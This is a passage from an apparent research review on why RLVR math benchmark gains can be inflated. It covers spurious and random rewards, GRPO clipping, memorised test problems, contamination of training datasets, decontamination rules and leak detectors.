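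The chat template may be one way that memorisation leads to a reported gain. When Wu and colleagues put the partial MATH-500 problems inside the Qwen template, the answer accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 53.6% to 20.2%. The template did not erase what the model had memorised, but the model recalled less of it. RLVR with the same template could restore that recall along with the model's ordinary skill, and both would count as improvement. The drop is only a rough measure of lost recall, since a model may treat a fragment in a user's message as a question to answer instead of a text to continue.

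Yan and colleagues, two of whom work at Alibaba, the company that develops Qwen, looked for such a change while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers, which should not teach it any mathematics. On MATH-500, the model came to assign a higher probability to the correct answers but a lower one to the full text of problem and answer. In Llama and OLMo models, both probabilities fell. The Qwen result is what more frequent recall would look like. But when analysing the model's internals, Yan and colleagues counted every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes much of what they wanted to show. Using a probe to sort the questions into leaked and not leaked before training would avoid this circularity.

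Recall alone does not easily explain the results on Minerva Math. Yan and colleagues report that Minerva Math and MATH-500 showed the largest changes after training with spurious rewards. Yet Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete almost none of the Minerva problems, even when given 80% of the text. Either the completion test misses contamination in Minerva, perhaps because its problems are longer, or most of the gain has another cause, such as learning the answer format.

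The retests by Hochlehnert and colleagues also give mixed evidence on whether gains come from memorised problems. LIMR and Oat-Zero, both trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved on AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025, as one would expect if training had mainly improved recall of the older problems. Open Reasoner Zero improved almost as much on AIME 2025 as on AIME 2024, so recall can explain very little of its gain, even though its starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, also completes 13.3% of AIME 2024 problems from memory when shown 60% of the text.

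## Why random and wrong rewards can raise scores

Part of an RLVR gain, such as better formatting or better recall of memorised answers, may not depend on the verifier being right. Researchers can measure that part by keeping the model, problems, algorithm and number of steps the same but replacing the verifier with a spurious reward, which carries no correct information about the answer. The spurious reward serves the same purpose as a placebo in a drug trial, where researchers attribute to the drug only the improvement beyond that of the placebo group.

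### Gains without correct answers

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this comparison on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using GRPO and a public set of mathematics problems. Each response earned 1 or 0 under one of five rules:

- Correct: the final answer matches the reference answer.
- Majority vote: it matches the most common of 64 answers that the model gave before training.
- Format: the response contains a box with something in it.
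- Incorrect: the answer matches a majority answer known to be wrong.
- Random: a coin toss decides, whatever the response.

The table shows gains on MATH-500, in points, from a starting score of 49.4%. The first column comes from co-author Nathan Lambert's Interconnects article, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, and the other two come from the June 2025 paper.

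| Reward | As announced | After 150 steps | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.6 | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 23.2 | 27.0 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | 21.2 | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| Format | 19.8 | 22.0 | 13.8 |
| Random | 15.8 | 15.6 | 21.4 |

After 300 steps, the gain from random rewards was 74% as large as the gain from correct rewards. But the gains from random and format rewards were less stable than the gain from correct rewards. Between steps 150 and 300, the gain from random rewards rose by 6 points, while the gain from format rewards fell by 8.

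On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points, and format, incorrect and random rewards each added about 10. But on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

The effect also depended on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with most of the rewards, but Llama and OLMo models did not improve or got worse with spurious ones. Shao and colleagues also tested two published methods that need few or no reference answers, one that trains on a single example and one that trains on the model's own majority answers. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on the others. If a new reward is tested only on Qwen, its success may therefore be due to the model.

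The disputed starting score inflates all the gains in the table. A follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reported that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the standard Qwen prompt. The paper describes such a prompt, which consists of meaningless placeholder text. Training with coin-toss rewards raised the score by only 2 points more than the irrelevant prompt did. This suggests that the untrained model already had much of the ability that random rewards bring out, but it does not explain how a coin toss could bring it out.

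When rewards are random, a response's advantage in GRPO is zero on average whether it is right or wrong, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If most of the rewarded responses are right, most of the penalised ones are too, so rewarding mostly right responses doesn't explain the higher scores.

### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. GRPO can make several updates from one batch of responses. It tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the response. With the usual setting, clipping blocks updates that would push the ratio further above 1.2 or further below 0.8, but allows updates that move it back toward that range.

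Under random rewards, updates are equally likely to raise or lower a token's probability. They cancel on average while the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one stays between 0.8 and 1.2. Clipping blocks further increases above 1.2 and further decreases below 0.8. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 85%. Its upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible to reach, so clipping can raise its probability but never lower it. A token at 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%, after which only updates that lower its probability take effect. Clipping therefore tends to favour what the model already does most often.

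One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share of responses containing Python to 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score from 49.4% to about 59.5%. That increase of about 10 points is roughly half of the 21-point gain.

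Shao and colleagues also changed the habit directly by making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, while the same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. These results fit the account well, since strengthening a habit should help a model only if the habit works for that model. But when they withheld the reward from any response containing Python, the incorrect reward still produced its full gain on MATH-500. Code is therefore only one of the behaviours involved, and they mention less repetition as another.

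A reward for wrong answers also carries some useful signal. Many of the wrong labels are close to the right value, and a response can match one only by finishing and giving a readable answer. Shao and colleagues suggest that this rewards reasoning that is largely correct. This signal may also explain why Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose model, began to use less code under incorrect rewards, when a rule that only strengthened existing habits would have made it use more. Before training, it used code in 92.2% of its responses, although its accuracy was 39.9% with code and 61.5% without.

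To test the effect of clipping, the team disabled it in three ways, two of which changed the batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch. Random rewards increased both code use and accuracy with clipping but brought no reliable improvement without it, although individual runs could rise or fall considerably by chance.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues reproduced the bias without a language model. They used a two-armed bandit, a standard test problem in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options, and made both options equally good on average. Training with REINFORCE, the basic algorithm from which GRPO descends, favoured neither option, but training with GRPO shifted the program towards whichever option it had been more likely to choose at the start.

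In an experiment that preceded the bandit, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards. RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the expected reward more closely than GRPO does, left its accuracy roughly unchanged. GRPO changed its accuracy considerably, raising it with one random seed and lowering it with another. The bandit shows that GRPO can produce a preference from random rewards, but not that the preference will be for better answers. The opposite results from the two seeds are a reason to distrust any single random-reward run.

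### The case against clipping

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiment with the same training problems and main settings, and reached the opposite conclusion. In their runs, accuracy often improved with clipping off and sometimes declined with it on. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2% at any point.

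They also derived a bound showing that, with their settings, the ordinary part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. They conclude that clipping is too weak for the model to learn anything from it.

This comparison considers only the size of the two parts, but their direction also matters. Under random rewards, the ordinary part has no consistent direction, so its accumulated effect grows only with the square root of the number of updates. If the clipping correction always pointed the same way, its effect would grow in proportion to the number of updates. Even if it were 17 times smaller, it would match the ordinary part after about 17² ≈ 290 updates. Real corrections are not that consistent, but the bound alone doesn't rule out clipping.

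The training runs are stronger evidence, and they also undermine the idea that random rewards work by concentrating the model on the responses it was already most likely to give. Chen and colleagues tracked entropy, a measure of how varied the model's responses are. Clipping lowered entropy, as the clipping account predicts. Without clipping, entropy rose, but accuracy could still improve.

The two teams may disagree partly because results vary so much between runs without clipping. Shao and colleagues saw this variation and attributed the gains to chance, while Chen and colleagues saw gains often enough to consider them a pattern. The teams also used different training software and prompts. It is still plausible that clipping contributed to the gains in the original setup, but the gains without clipping need another explanation.

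### Memorised answers and arithmetic that nobody has published

Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favours likely tokens but argue that, on MATH-500, those tokens reproduce memorised solutions. If they are right, random rewards should not raise scores on problems that the model cannot have seen. To test this, they wrote a program to generate RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic expressions built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step expressions or 700 ten-step ones, and tested it on another 300 of the same length.

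The answers are long decimals, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never be 1. Wu and colleagues gave partial credit instead. For a model answer a and a true answer b,

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the true answer is 8,586.0 and the model gives 8,586.5, the absolute error costs 0.25 and the relative error almost nothing, so the reward is about 0.75. An answer of 8,596 still earns about 0.5.

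With this reward, the model improved steadily on both sets. Its score eventually exceeded the starting model's average when counting only the best of 16 responses to each problem. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most a marginal improvement, which faded as the calculations grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

The memory account predicts this result, but RandomCalculation differs from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. Its correct reward gives partial credit, which is more informative than the yes-or-no reward used on MATH-500. Long decimal arithmetic also gives the model fewer chances to reach a correct answer through a better habit, such as switching to code. Wu and colleagues report that the model typically gives tokens in the ten-step problems a probability of about 50%, at which clipping has little effect. Any unfamiliar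 task could produce such uncertainty, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having memorised a problem from the effect of being familiar with that kind of problem.

Yan and colleagues looked for memorized answers inside one of the models Shao and colleagues had trained. They counted every MATH-500 question that went from wrong to right after training as leaked, then reset parts of the network to their state before training. Resetting part of layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy on the leaked questions from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on questions they classed as stable hardly changed. But the untrained model scored 78% on the leaked questions in this test, even though the team had chosen them because that model had got them wrong. It could evidently answer many of them under slightly different conditions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training unlocked a memorized answer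 to each one.

In the team's most specific test, a detector examined the model's activity at layer 19, and the software halved the activity of 50 neurons only if the pattern looked like memory retrieval. The detector fired on 79 of 128 questions whose answers had changed from wrong to right, and 19 of those answers became wrong again. It never fired on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

By this measure, recall through these neurons was necessary for 15% of the newly correct answers, or 3.8 points on the 500-question test. The true contribution could be larger, because the model may store answers in many places, or smaller, because disturbing 50 active neurons might disrupt some ordinary reasoning. On LiveMathBench, the small improvement came on the same questions whether the reward was correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute that improvement to formatting and existing skill,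 so even their account allows that random or incorrect rewards could raise scores without the model recalling memorized answers.

### Less disturbance in stronger models

Chen and colleagues offer an explanation that requires neither clipping nor memory. Random rewards sometimes penalise right answers and reward wrong ones, and they argue that this does less damage to a model that is usually right. Suppose c of the G responses in a group are correct. Add up, over the correct responses, each one's reward minus the group's mean. With a perfect verifier the total is c(G − c)/G. They define the damage as the amount by which a random reward falls short of this total:

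expected damage = c(G − c)/G
variance of the damage = c(G − c)/(4G)

In a group of 16 responses with 8 correct, the expected damage is 4 and its standard deviation is 1. With 14 correct, the expected damage falls to 1.75 and the standard deviation to 0.66. This matches Chen and colleagues' observation that accuracy fluctuates less during random-reward training when the model starts near 70% than when it starts near 50%.

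However, the formula does not explain why accuracy should rise. The expected damage equals the total that a perfect verifier would provide, so random rewards leave an average signal of zero for every value of c. The formula is also symmetric, so a model with two correct responses out of 16 has the same expected damage as one with 14. Chen and colleagues add that, for a strong model, more of the damage comes from unrewarded right answers than from rewarded wrong ones. That may make training safer, but it still gives the model no direction for improvement.

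In their experiments, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, gained about as much from random rewards as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did, so the effect is not confined to Qwen. Without clipping, the Llama model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its training broke down at around step 150. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much. When the training problems came from past AIME contests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance fluctuated without improving much, but R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the larger QwQ-32B improved.

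The 1.5-billion-parameter model may also have seen MATH-500, so its failure to improve suggests that contamination alone is not enough to produce a gain. The distilled Llama model is not evidence that gains can occur without contamination, because Chen and colleagues report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both its base model and its teacher.

### Skill that the model does not yet use

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues avoided that problem by testing on newly generated arithmetic word problems. They compared two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, after five billion tokens of mid-training. Mid-training uses more carefully selected and task-focused text.

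The two checkpoints trained on the same stored responses with the same coin-toss rewards, so both had the same number of right answers rewarded by luck. Any difference in the outcome must then come from the model being trained. The team ran each combination 16 times.

| Source of the responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy (%) | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
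| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of responses, which the damage formula cannot explain. Mao and colleagues conclude that this checkpoint had usable skill it did not yet show, and that even random updates could bring it out. They use the term "reachability" for what a model can attain under a given training procedure.

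In a second experiment, the team replaced each question in the training prompts with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Trained on these prompts, a later mid-training checkpoint rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model could not have learned to solve particular problems from either kind of prompt, so the instruction must have triggered some general behaviour that training then strengthened.

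That behaviour may be shallow. The instruction asks for the final answer after four hash marks. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, learning this format accounted for most of a 64-point gain. If the grader looks for answers only after the hash marks, some of the OLMo runs may have improved for the same reason. Mao and colleagues themselves say the model may simply have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

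The gains were also erratic. The mean gain was 4.5 points and the best run gained 66.5, so most runs gained little or declined. Across 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to 26.8 points and exceeded 10 at only three. Reachability describes these differences, but it does not yet predict which checkpoints will respond or explain why only some runs succeed.

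### Which models and tasks respond

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, asked whether surprising RL results hold beyond Qwen and mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics or logic puzzles with several rewards. They propose that spurious rewards work when a model is already good at a task, as measured by pass@k, whether or not it has seen the test. The table shows some of their results as gains in points. "Operation" and "Counterfactual" are sections of KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar rules. SynLogic and BBH are other reasoning tests.

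| Model and test | Start (%) | Correct | Random | Incorrect | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 30.2 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 14.5 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 55.2 | 26.4 | 33.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | 17.2 | 62.4 | 13.6 | −4.4 | 4.4 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 41.1 | 8.7 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen, BBH | 45.2 | 17.5 | −12.5 | −14.9 | −0.8 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 6.1 | −5.7 | −6.1 | −1.0 |
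| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

The Operation results are hard to explain by memorization. Neither model could complete any of those questions from a partial prompt, yet random rewards raised both models' scores. Llama gained 8.8 points on Operation but lost 5.7 on MATH-500, so random rewards can help or hurt the same model depending on the task.

A model's existing skill at a task predicts whether random or wrong rewards will raise its score better than contamination does, but not perfectly. Both models count as strong on the Counterfactual questions, yet incorrect rewards lowered their scores. Random rewards also raised Qwen's score by 8.7 points on SynLogic, where it counts as weak. "Already good at the task" is also broad and could mean knowing the format, having a useful habit or remembering similar problems.

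Other surprising results followed a similar pattern. Training Qwen on its own majority answers added 28.6 points on MATH-500, almost as much as training on correct answers, but only 1.3 points on SynLogic, where correct answers added 41.1. Training on a single example generally helped only with tasks of the same kind. Only correct rewards raised scores for every model and test in the table.

The competing explanations are largely compatible. GRPO's clipping, or chance, can change a model's behavior even when the reward carries no information about correctness. Whether that change raises the score depends on what the model already tended to do, such as write useful code, recall an answer or follow a familiar format. The mix of causes probably differs between models and tests, and no experiment so far has measured how much each cause contributed to a single gain.

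### What a placebo run can measure

Placebo runs, such as those trained with random or format rewards, are useful even though researchers dispute why they raise scores. Shao and colleagues recommend them as a routine control in the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards*. Subtracting a placebo run's gain from the correct-reward run's gain estimates how much of the improvement needed correct feedback.

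For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the estimate of how much of the gain needed correct feedback depends on the control and on when training stops. After 300 steps, subtracting the random-reward gain leaves 7.7 points, and subtracting the format-reward gain leaves 15.3. After 150 steps, the figures are 13.2 and 6.8, respectively. The estimate therefore ranges from about 7 to 15 points out of 29, and a single control run would have made it look more exact than it is.

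Random and format rewards also control for different things. A format reward teaches the model to put its answer where the grader extracts it, so it directly measures the gain from formatting. A random reward measures the algorithm's effect when the reward is noise. In experiments by Oertell and colleagues, random rewards left accuracy flat under RLOO, so subtracting the random-reward gain would have removed nothing. A correct reward under RLOO could still have taught the model to box its answers, and only the format run would have revealed this.

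Subtracting a placebo reward's effect from the gain under correct rewards is misleading if the placebo lowers the score. On BBH, correct rewards raised Qwen's score by 17.5 points and random rewards lowered it by 12.5, so subtraction gives 30 points even though the model improved by only 17.5. The drop under random rewards shows only that noise alone did not produce the improvement. Subtraction also assumes that the effects add up, which they may not. If correct rewards and format rewards both fix the same 50 badly formatted answers, subtraction removes them properly, but any interaction between better formatting and better reasoning would remain in the difference.

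Subtracting the gain from random rewards from the gain from correct ones doesn't isolate new ability either. Correct feedback can make a model more reliable on problems it already solves occasionally, and it can strengthen the recall of memorised answers more efficiently than random rewards can. The OLMo checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained an average of 79.5 points from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones, so about 75 points depended on correct feedback. But the checkpoint started at 2.5%, and if it solved each problem in 2.5% of its attempts, it would have solved more than 99% of them at least once in 256 tries, before any reinforcement learning.

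## Test problems in the post-training data

Even a correct reward can produce a misleading gain if the model trains on problems that later appear in the test. Test problems can enter post-training with worked solutions in supervised fine-tuning, or as practice problems in RLVR. Many RLVR datasets are public, so researchers can search them directly for test problems.

### How one leak reaches many datasets

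*RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) traced the origins of 1,450,827 mathematics problems from 13 RLVR datasets and the older collections behind them. Its system, ATLAS, went through the datasets in order of release, converted each problem's text to a short code (a hash) and recorded where that code first appeared. A reworded problem gets a different code, so for unmatched problems ATLAS searched for the text closest in meaning, and the researchers checked the matches by hand.

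Over 99% of the problems came from 20 original sources. The two largest, one of school exercises and one of olympiad problems, supplied 44%. Developers usually build a new RLVR dataset by filtering, rewriting and merging older ones, so a test problem in an early collection can reach many later datasets without anyone adding it deliberately. Its form may also change along the way. Eurus-2-RL-Data, for example, contains multiple-choice questions from NuminaMath rewritten as open questions, and many later datasets inherited the new versions.

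Replication is also weaker evidence when the training datasets draw on the same sources. If two teams train on datasets with different names and both report a gain on the same test, both datasets may contain the same leaked problems.

Huang and colleagues compared the training problems with 14 mathematics tests and found 36,148 that were at least 90% similar to a test problem. Some training datasets included entire tests, such as Omni-MATH and HARP. Tests also overlap with one another. DeepScaleR's training data contains an Omni-MATH problem about a game between Archimedes and Brahmagupta, and MATH-500 contains almost the same problem. A developer who trains a model on Omni-MATH therefore trains it on a near copy of a MATH-500 problem, even if MATH-500 itself is left out of the training data.

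Even a recently released test can be contaminated by older training data if its problems are adapted from existing ones. Big-Math, a training set from early 2025, has a problem about finding the maximum number of moves, in terms of n, in a game on nine cells that ends with the number 2^n. IMO-AnswerBench, released that November, has the same problem with an added story about a genie and a final number of 2^40. Big-Math's listed answer is a formula, and setting n = 40 in it gives 200,293,447, the answer listed in IMO-AnswerBench.

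### What cleaning rules catch and discard

Developers who want to remove test problems need a rule for deciding what counts as a match. A strict rule misses reworded copies, and a loose one removes useful training problems. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) measured both kinds of error for eight rules. The study covered 16 public RLVR datasets, with 1,673,514 training problems, and six tests: MATH-500, GSM8K, AMC 2023 and the AIME contests of 2024, 2025 and 2026.

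The narrowest rule removes only exact or nearly exact copies of test problems. A second rule also removes problems that share many word sequences with a test problem. Five more add a check using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They remove a problem if the cosine similarity between its numbers and a test problem's meets a threshold. The last rule removes exact copies, has a language model judge many of the less certain matches, and applies fixed thresholds to the rest.

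Two reviewers labelled 594 pairs of training and test problems without seeing the similarity scores or dataset names. They agreed on 89.4%, and a third review settled the rest. Xin set aside 146 of the pairs, from three datasets and a separate group of test questions, to check whether the rules worked on new material. The table gives results for these 146 pairs. Precision is the share of removed pairs that were overlaps, and recall is the share of confirmed overlaps that the rule found.

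| Rule | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Problems removed from all 16 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | 100 | 7 | 82 |
| Shared word sequences | 70 | 30 | 1,021 |
| Similarity of at least 0.95 | 82 | 63 | 1,491 |
| Similarity of at least 0.90 | 67 | 88 | 2,720 |
| Similarity of at least 0.80 | 16 | 99 | 16,067 |
| AI judge | 98 | 98 | 1,314 |

Exact matching missed 93% of the confirmed overlaps. The loosest embedding-similarity threshold found nearly all of them, but most of its matches were false positives. Contest problems often share a scenario but differ in their numbers. An embedding model places these variants close together even though their answers differ, so no single threshold separates them from copies. An AI judge can compare the numbers and what each problem asks for.

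A training problem can resemble several test problems, so removing it may be correct even if one of the matches is false. Xin therefore drew a second sample of 80 training problems and had the reviewers check every match for each. The 0.80 threshold would have removed 59 of the 80, and 52 of those were different problems from the ones they matched. The AI-judge rule removed six. None of these was a confirmed mistake, but one case was unresolved. Six removals are too few to establish that the rule is safe, because even if all six were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 39%.

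The rules' precision also varied with the material. On the other 448 pairs, the word-sequence rule's precision was 18%, down from 70%, and none of the similarity rules exceeded 22%. The AI-judge rule's precision was 95%, or 81% if every pair that the reviewers found uncertain counts as a mistake. Its recall was also high, but Xin could count only overlaps that at least one of the search methods had proposed. A translated or heavily reworded copy that they all missed would not lower any rule's recall.

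### Why the two counts differ

ATLAS found 36,148 overlaps, about 27 times the 1,314 problems that Xin's AI-judge rule removed from a somewhat larger pool. Part of the difference comes from how each defined an overlap. Huang and colleagues counted every match above 90% similarity, while Xin's reviewers did not count a problem if both its numbers and its answer were different.

A stricter definition can't explain the whole difference. Even the 0.80 threshold, under which most removals in the reviewed sample were mistakes, removed fewer than half as many problems as ATLAS counted. The choice of tests probably matters a lot. ATLAS checked 14 tests, including the ones that some datasets contain in full, and Xin checked six. The two projects also covered different datasets and used different embedding models, so a similarity of 90% in one may not correspond to 90% in the other. Xin's six tests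 did not include OlympiadBench or Minerva Math, which many RLVR papers use, so the lower count does not cover them.

To judge how far a reported gain may be inflated, the share of the test's problems that appear in the training data is more useful than the share of the training data that comes from the test. If a dataset of 40,000 problems includes all 30 from one AIME contest, the whole test has leaked, even though its problems make up only 0.075% of the dataset.

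### Leaks in supervised training and in reinforcement learning

*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* measures how much leaked problems raise scores at each training stage. The researchers took 622 problems, a random half of those in six tests, and added them to the supervised training data, the reinforcement learning data, both or neither. Five tests covered mathematics and one, GPQA Diamond, covered graduate-level science. In supervised training, the leaked problems came with worked solutions from a stronger model. The table gives average pass@1 over the six tests, in percent.

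| Supervised data | RL data | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.18 | 14.66 |
| Clean | None | 38.41 | 33.25 |
| Clean | Clean | 40.53 | 35.37 |
| Clean | With test problems | 39.72 | 37.59 |
| With test problems | None | 47.23 | 40.68 |
| With test problems | Clean | 45.55 | 41.68 |
| With test problems | With test problems | 44.96 | 38.99 |

Leaked problems in the supervised data raised Qwen's score by 8.8 points and Llama's by 7.4. Only half of each test had leaked, so a complete leak might have added more. Leaked problems in the RL data made no consistent difference. After clean supervised training, they lowered Qwen's score by 0.8 points and raised Llama's by 2.2. After contaminated supervised training, they lowered Qwen's by 0.6 and Llama's by 2.7. Three of the six tests have only 30 or 40 problems, so chance could easily produce differences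 of this size.

In the supervised stage, Qwen trained on each leaked problem with its full solution 15 times (three copies, five passes through the data). In reinforcement learning, it trained on each leaked problem only twice, without a solution. A longer RL stage might have a larger effect. The clean data may also contain some reworded test problems, because the researchers filtered it only for shared sequences of 13 words or tokens. Any that remained would make the contaminated and clean runs look more alike.

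When test problems leak into the supervised training data, the effect on the reported RLVR gain depends on the baseline. For Qwen, RL on clean data raised the score by 2.1 points after clean supervised training but lowered it by 1.7 after contaminated supervised training. Measuring from the contaminated supervised model would therefore understate the benefit of RL. With the original instruction-tuned model as the baseline, the reported gain for the whole pipeline would be 18.4 points, compared with 13.4 without the leak.

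Huang and colleagues instead removed leaked problems from two RLVR datasets, DeepScaleR and DAPO-Math-17k, and trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on the original and cleaned versions. Cleaning raised the average score on seven tests by 0.2 to 1.7 points in all four comparisons. They suggest that the leaked problems may have been noisy or hard to learn from. But on MATH-500, which they used to choose checkpoints and left out of the average, cleaning lowered the score in three of the four comparisons. These small, mixed differences are weak evidence that cleaning helps, though they are consistent with the finding that leaks in the RL data add little to test scores.

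### Training on the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, took contamination to its extreme and trained models with GRPO directly on the test problems. They compared these models with ones trained on the ordinary training problems from the same benchmark, using what they call the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG). Both scores in the formula are pass@1 on the test:

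OPG = (score after training on the test − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test

If one model scores 80% after training on the test set and another scores 60% after training on the training set, the gap is (80 − 60)/80 = 25%. For GRPO, the gap was close to zero. The table gives scores in percent for two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models.

| Model and test | Before RL | RL on 10% of training set | RL on full training set | RL on test | OPG |
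|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, MATH | 62.20 | 63.88 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00 |
| 7B, MATH | 68.80 | 73.64 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.02 | 82.95 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.40 | 88.76 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a separate test set no longer shows whether an RL-trained model can generalise. They also use altered problems to support this claim. Another reading is that models learn very little about individual problems from this training. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model gained almost as much from a tenth of the training set as from all of it. That would make sense if RL mostly improved general habits, such as finishing a response and presenting the answer properly, which a model can practise on almost any problems.

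Prior exposure could also narrow the gap between training on the training set and training on the test. Qwen2.5 models can complete some MATH-500 problems from memory, so training on the test may give them little that is new. Chen and colleagues argue that leakage in the starting model does not explain their result, because the trained models clearly outperform the starting model. But better recall alone could raise a score. The results with Llama-3-8B are stronger evidence, because Llama models show fewer signs of having memorised MATH. Llama-3-8B scored 43.75% on MATH after training on the training set and 43.82% after training on the test. On GSM8K, the corresponding scores were 87.45% and 88.40%.

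The training was also too short to show how much RL can memorise. The model made at most 25 scored attempts at each test problem (five passes over the data, with five responses per pass), and it could learn nothing from problems it never solved. With thousands of attempts per problem, a model might eventually reach some answers by luck and have them reinforced. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may memorise faster.

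The supervised comparison is a poor standard for the size of a normal gap, because the training made the model worse. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.8% before any of this training. It scored 64.2% after supervised training on the test set and 42.0% after supervised training on worked solutions from the training set, a relative gap of 34.6%. The figures do show that supervised training can transfer test answers more directly than RL.

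Training on the test may still have had a small effect. Chen and colleagues reported 16 further comparisons, which covered a different RL algorithm, Llama, other subjects and different penalties for drifting from the starting model. The model trained on the test scored higher in all 16, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and about half a point on average. Several comparisons share a starting model, so they are not independent, but chance alone would rarely favor the same side in all 16. Half a point is far less than the 7 to 9 points from leaked solutions in supervised training.

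### Detecting leaks from probabilities

When the training data is private, outsiders have to look for leaks in the trained model. Partial-prompt probes test whether it can recite a problem. Statistical detectors instead give each problem a score and check whether problems from the training data tend to score higher than others. The simplest score is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of its own response:

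score = (1/L) × log P(response | problem)

where L is the number of tokens in the response. Supervised training raises the probability of the solutions it shows the model, so the model tends to answer leaked problems with more confidence. A variant called Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, usually the lowest fifth. Another, LiRA, divides the score by the one a reference model gives the same response. This helps to correct for responses that any model would find predictable.

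Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen leaked problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. If two leaked problems score 0.9 and 0.4 and two clean ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the leaked problem scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

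*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that some of these detectors work well at first on leaks in supervised training. On the contaminated Qwen model, the simple score had an AUROC of 0.75 and LiRA 0.89. After a short GRPO stage on clean problems, these fell to 0.61 and 0.80. On Llama, LiRA fell from 0.87 to 0.64. After 156 steps of GRPO on Qwen, the detectors that use only the model's own probabilities performed close to chance.

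After the short GRPO stage, the contaminated Qwen model was still 5.0 points ahead of the one that had only clean training, so it had not forgotten the leaked problems. But GRPO had made the model more confident in general, and its probabilities on leaked and clean problems had become harder to tell apart. The researchers attribute this to GRPO's clipping rule, which they argue leaves more room for confidence to rise on clean problems, where it started lower. Without clipping, the AUROC of the simple score fell by 2 points on a 100-point scale, instead of 14.

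Detection was also poor when the leak came after a model had learned to reason at length. Further supervised training on leaked problems raised the average scores of four such models by 2.7 to 11.8 points, but LiRA's average AUROC was only 0.59. The models also became more confident on the clean half of each test, so some of the score increase may come from learning that carries over to similar problems. If a detector finds no leak in a model that reasons at length, that is little evidence that the model is clean.

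### Entropy and internal representations

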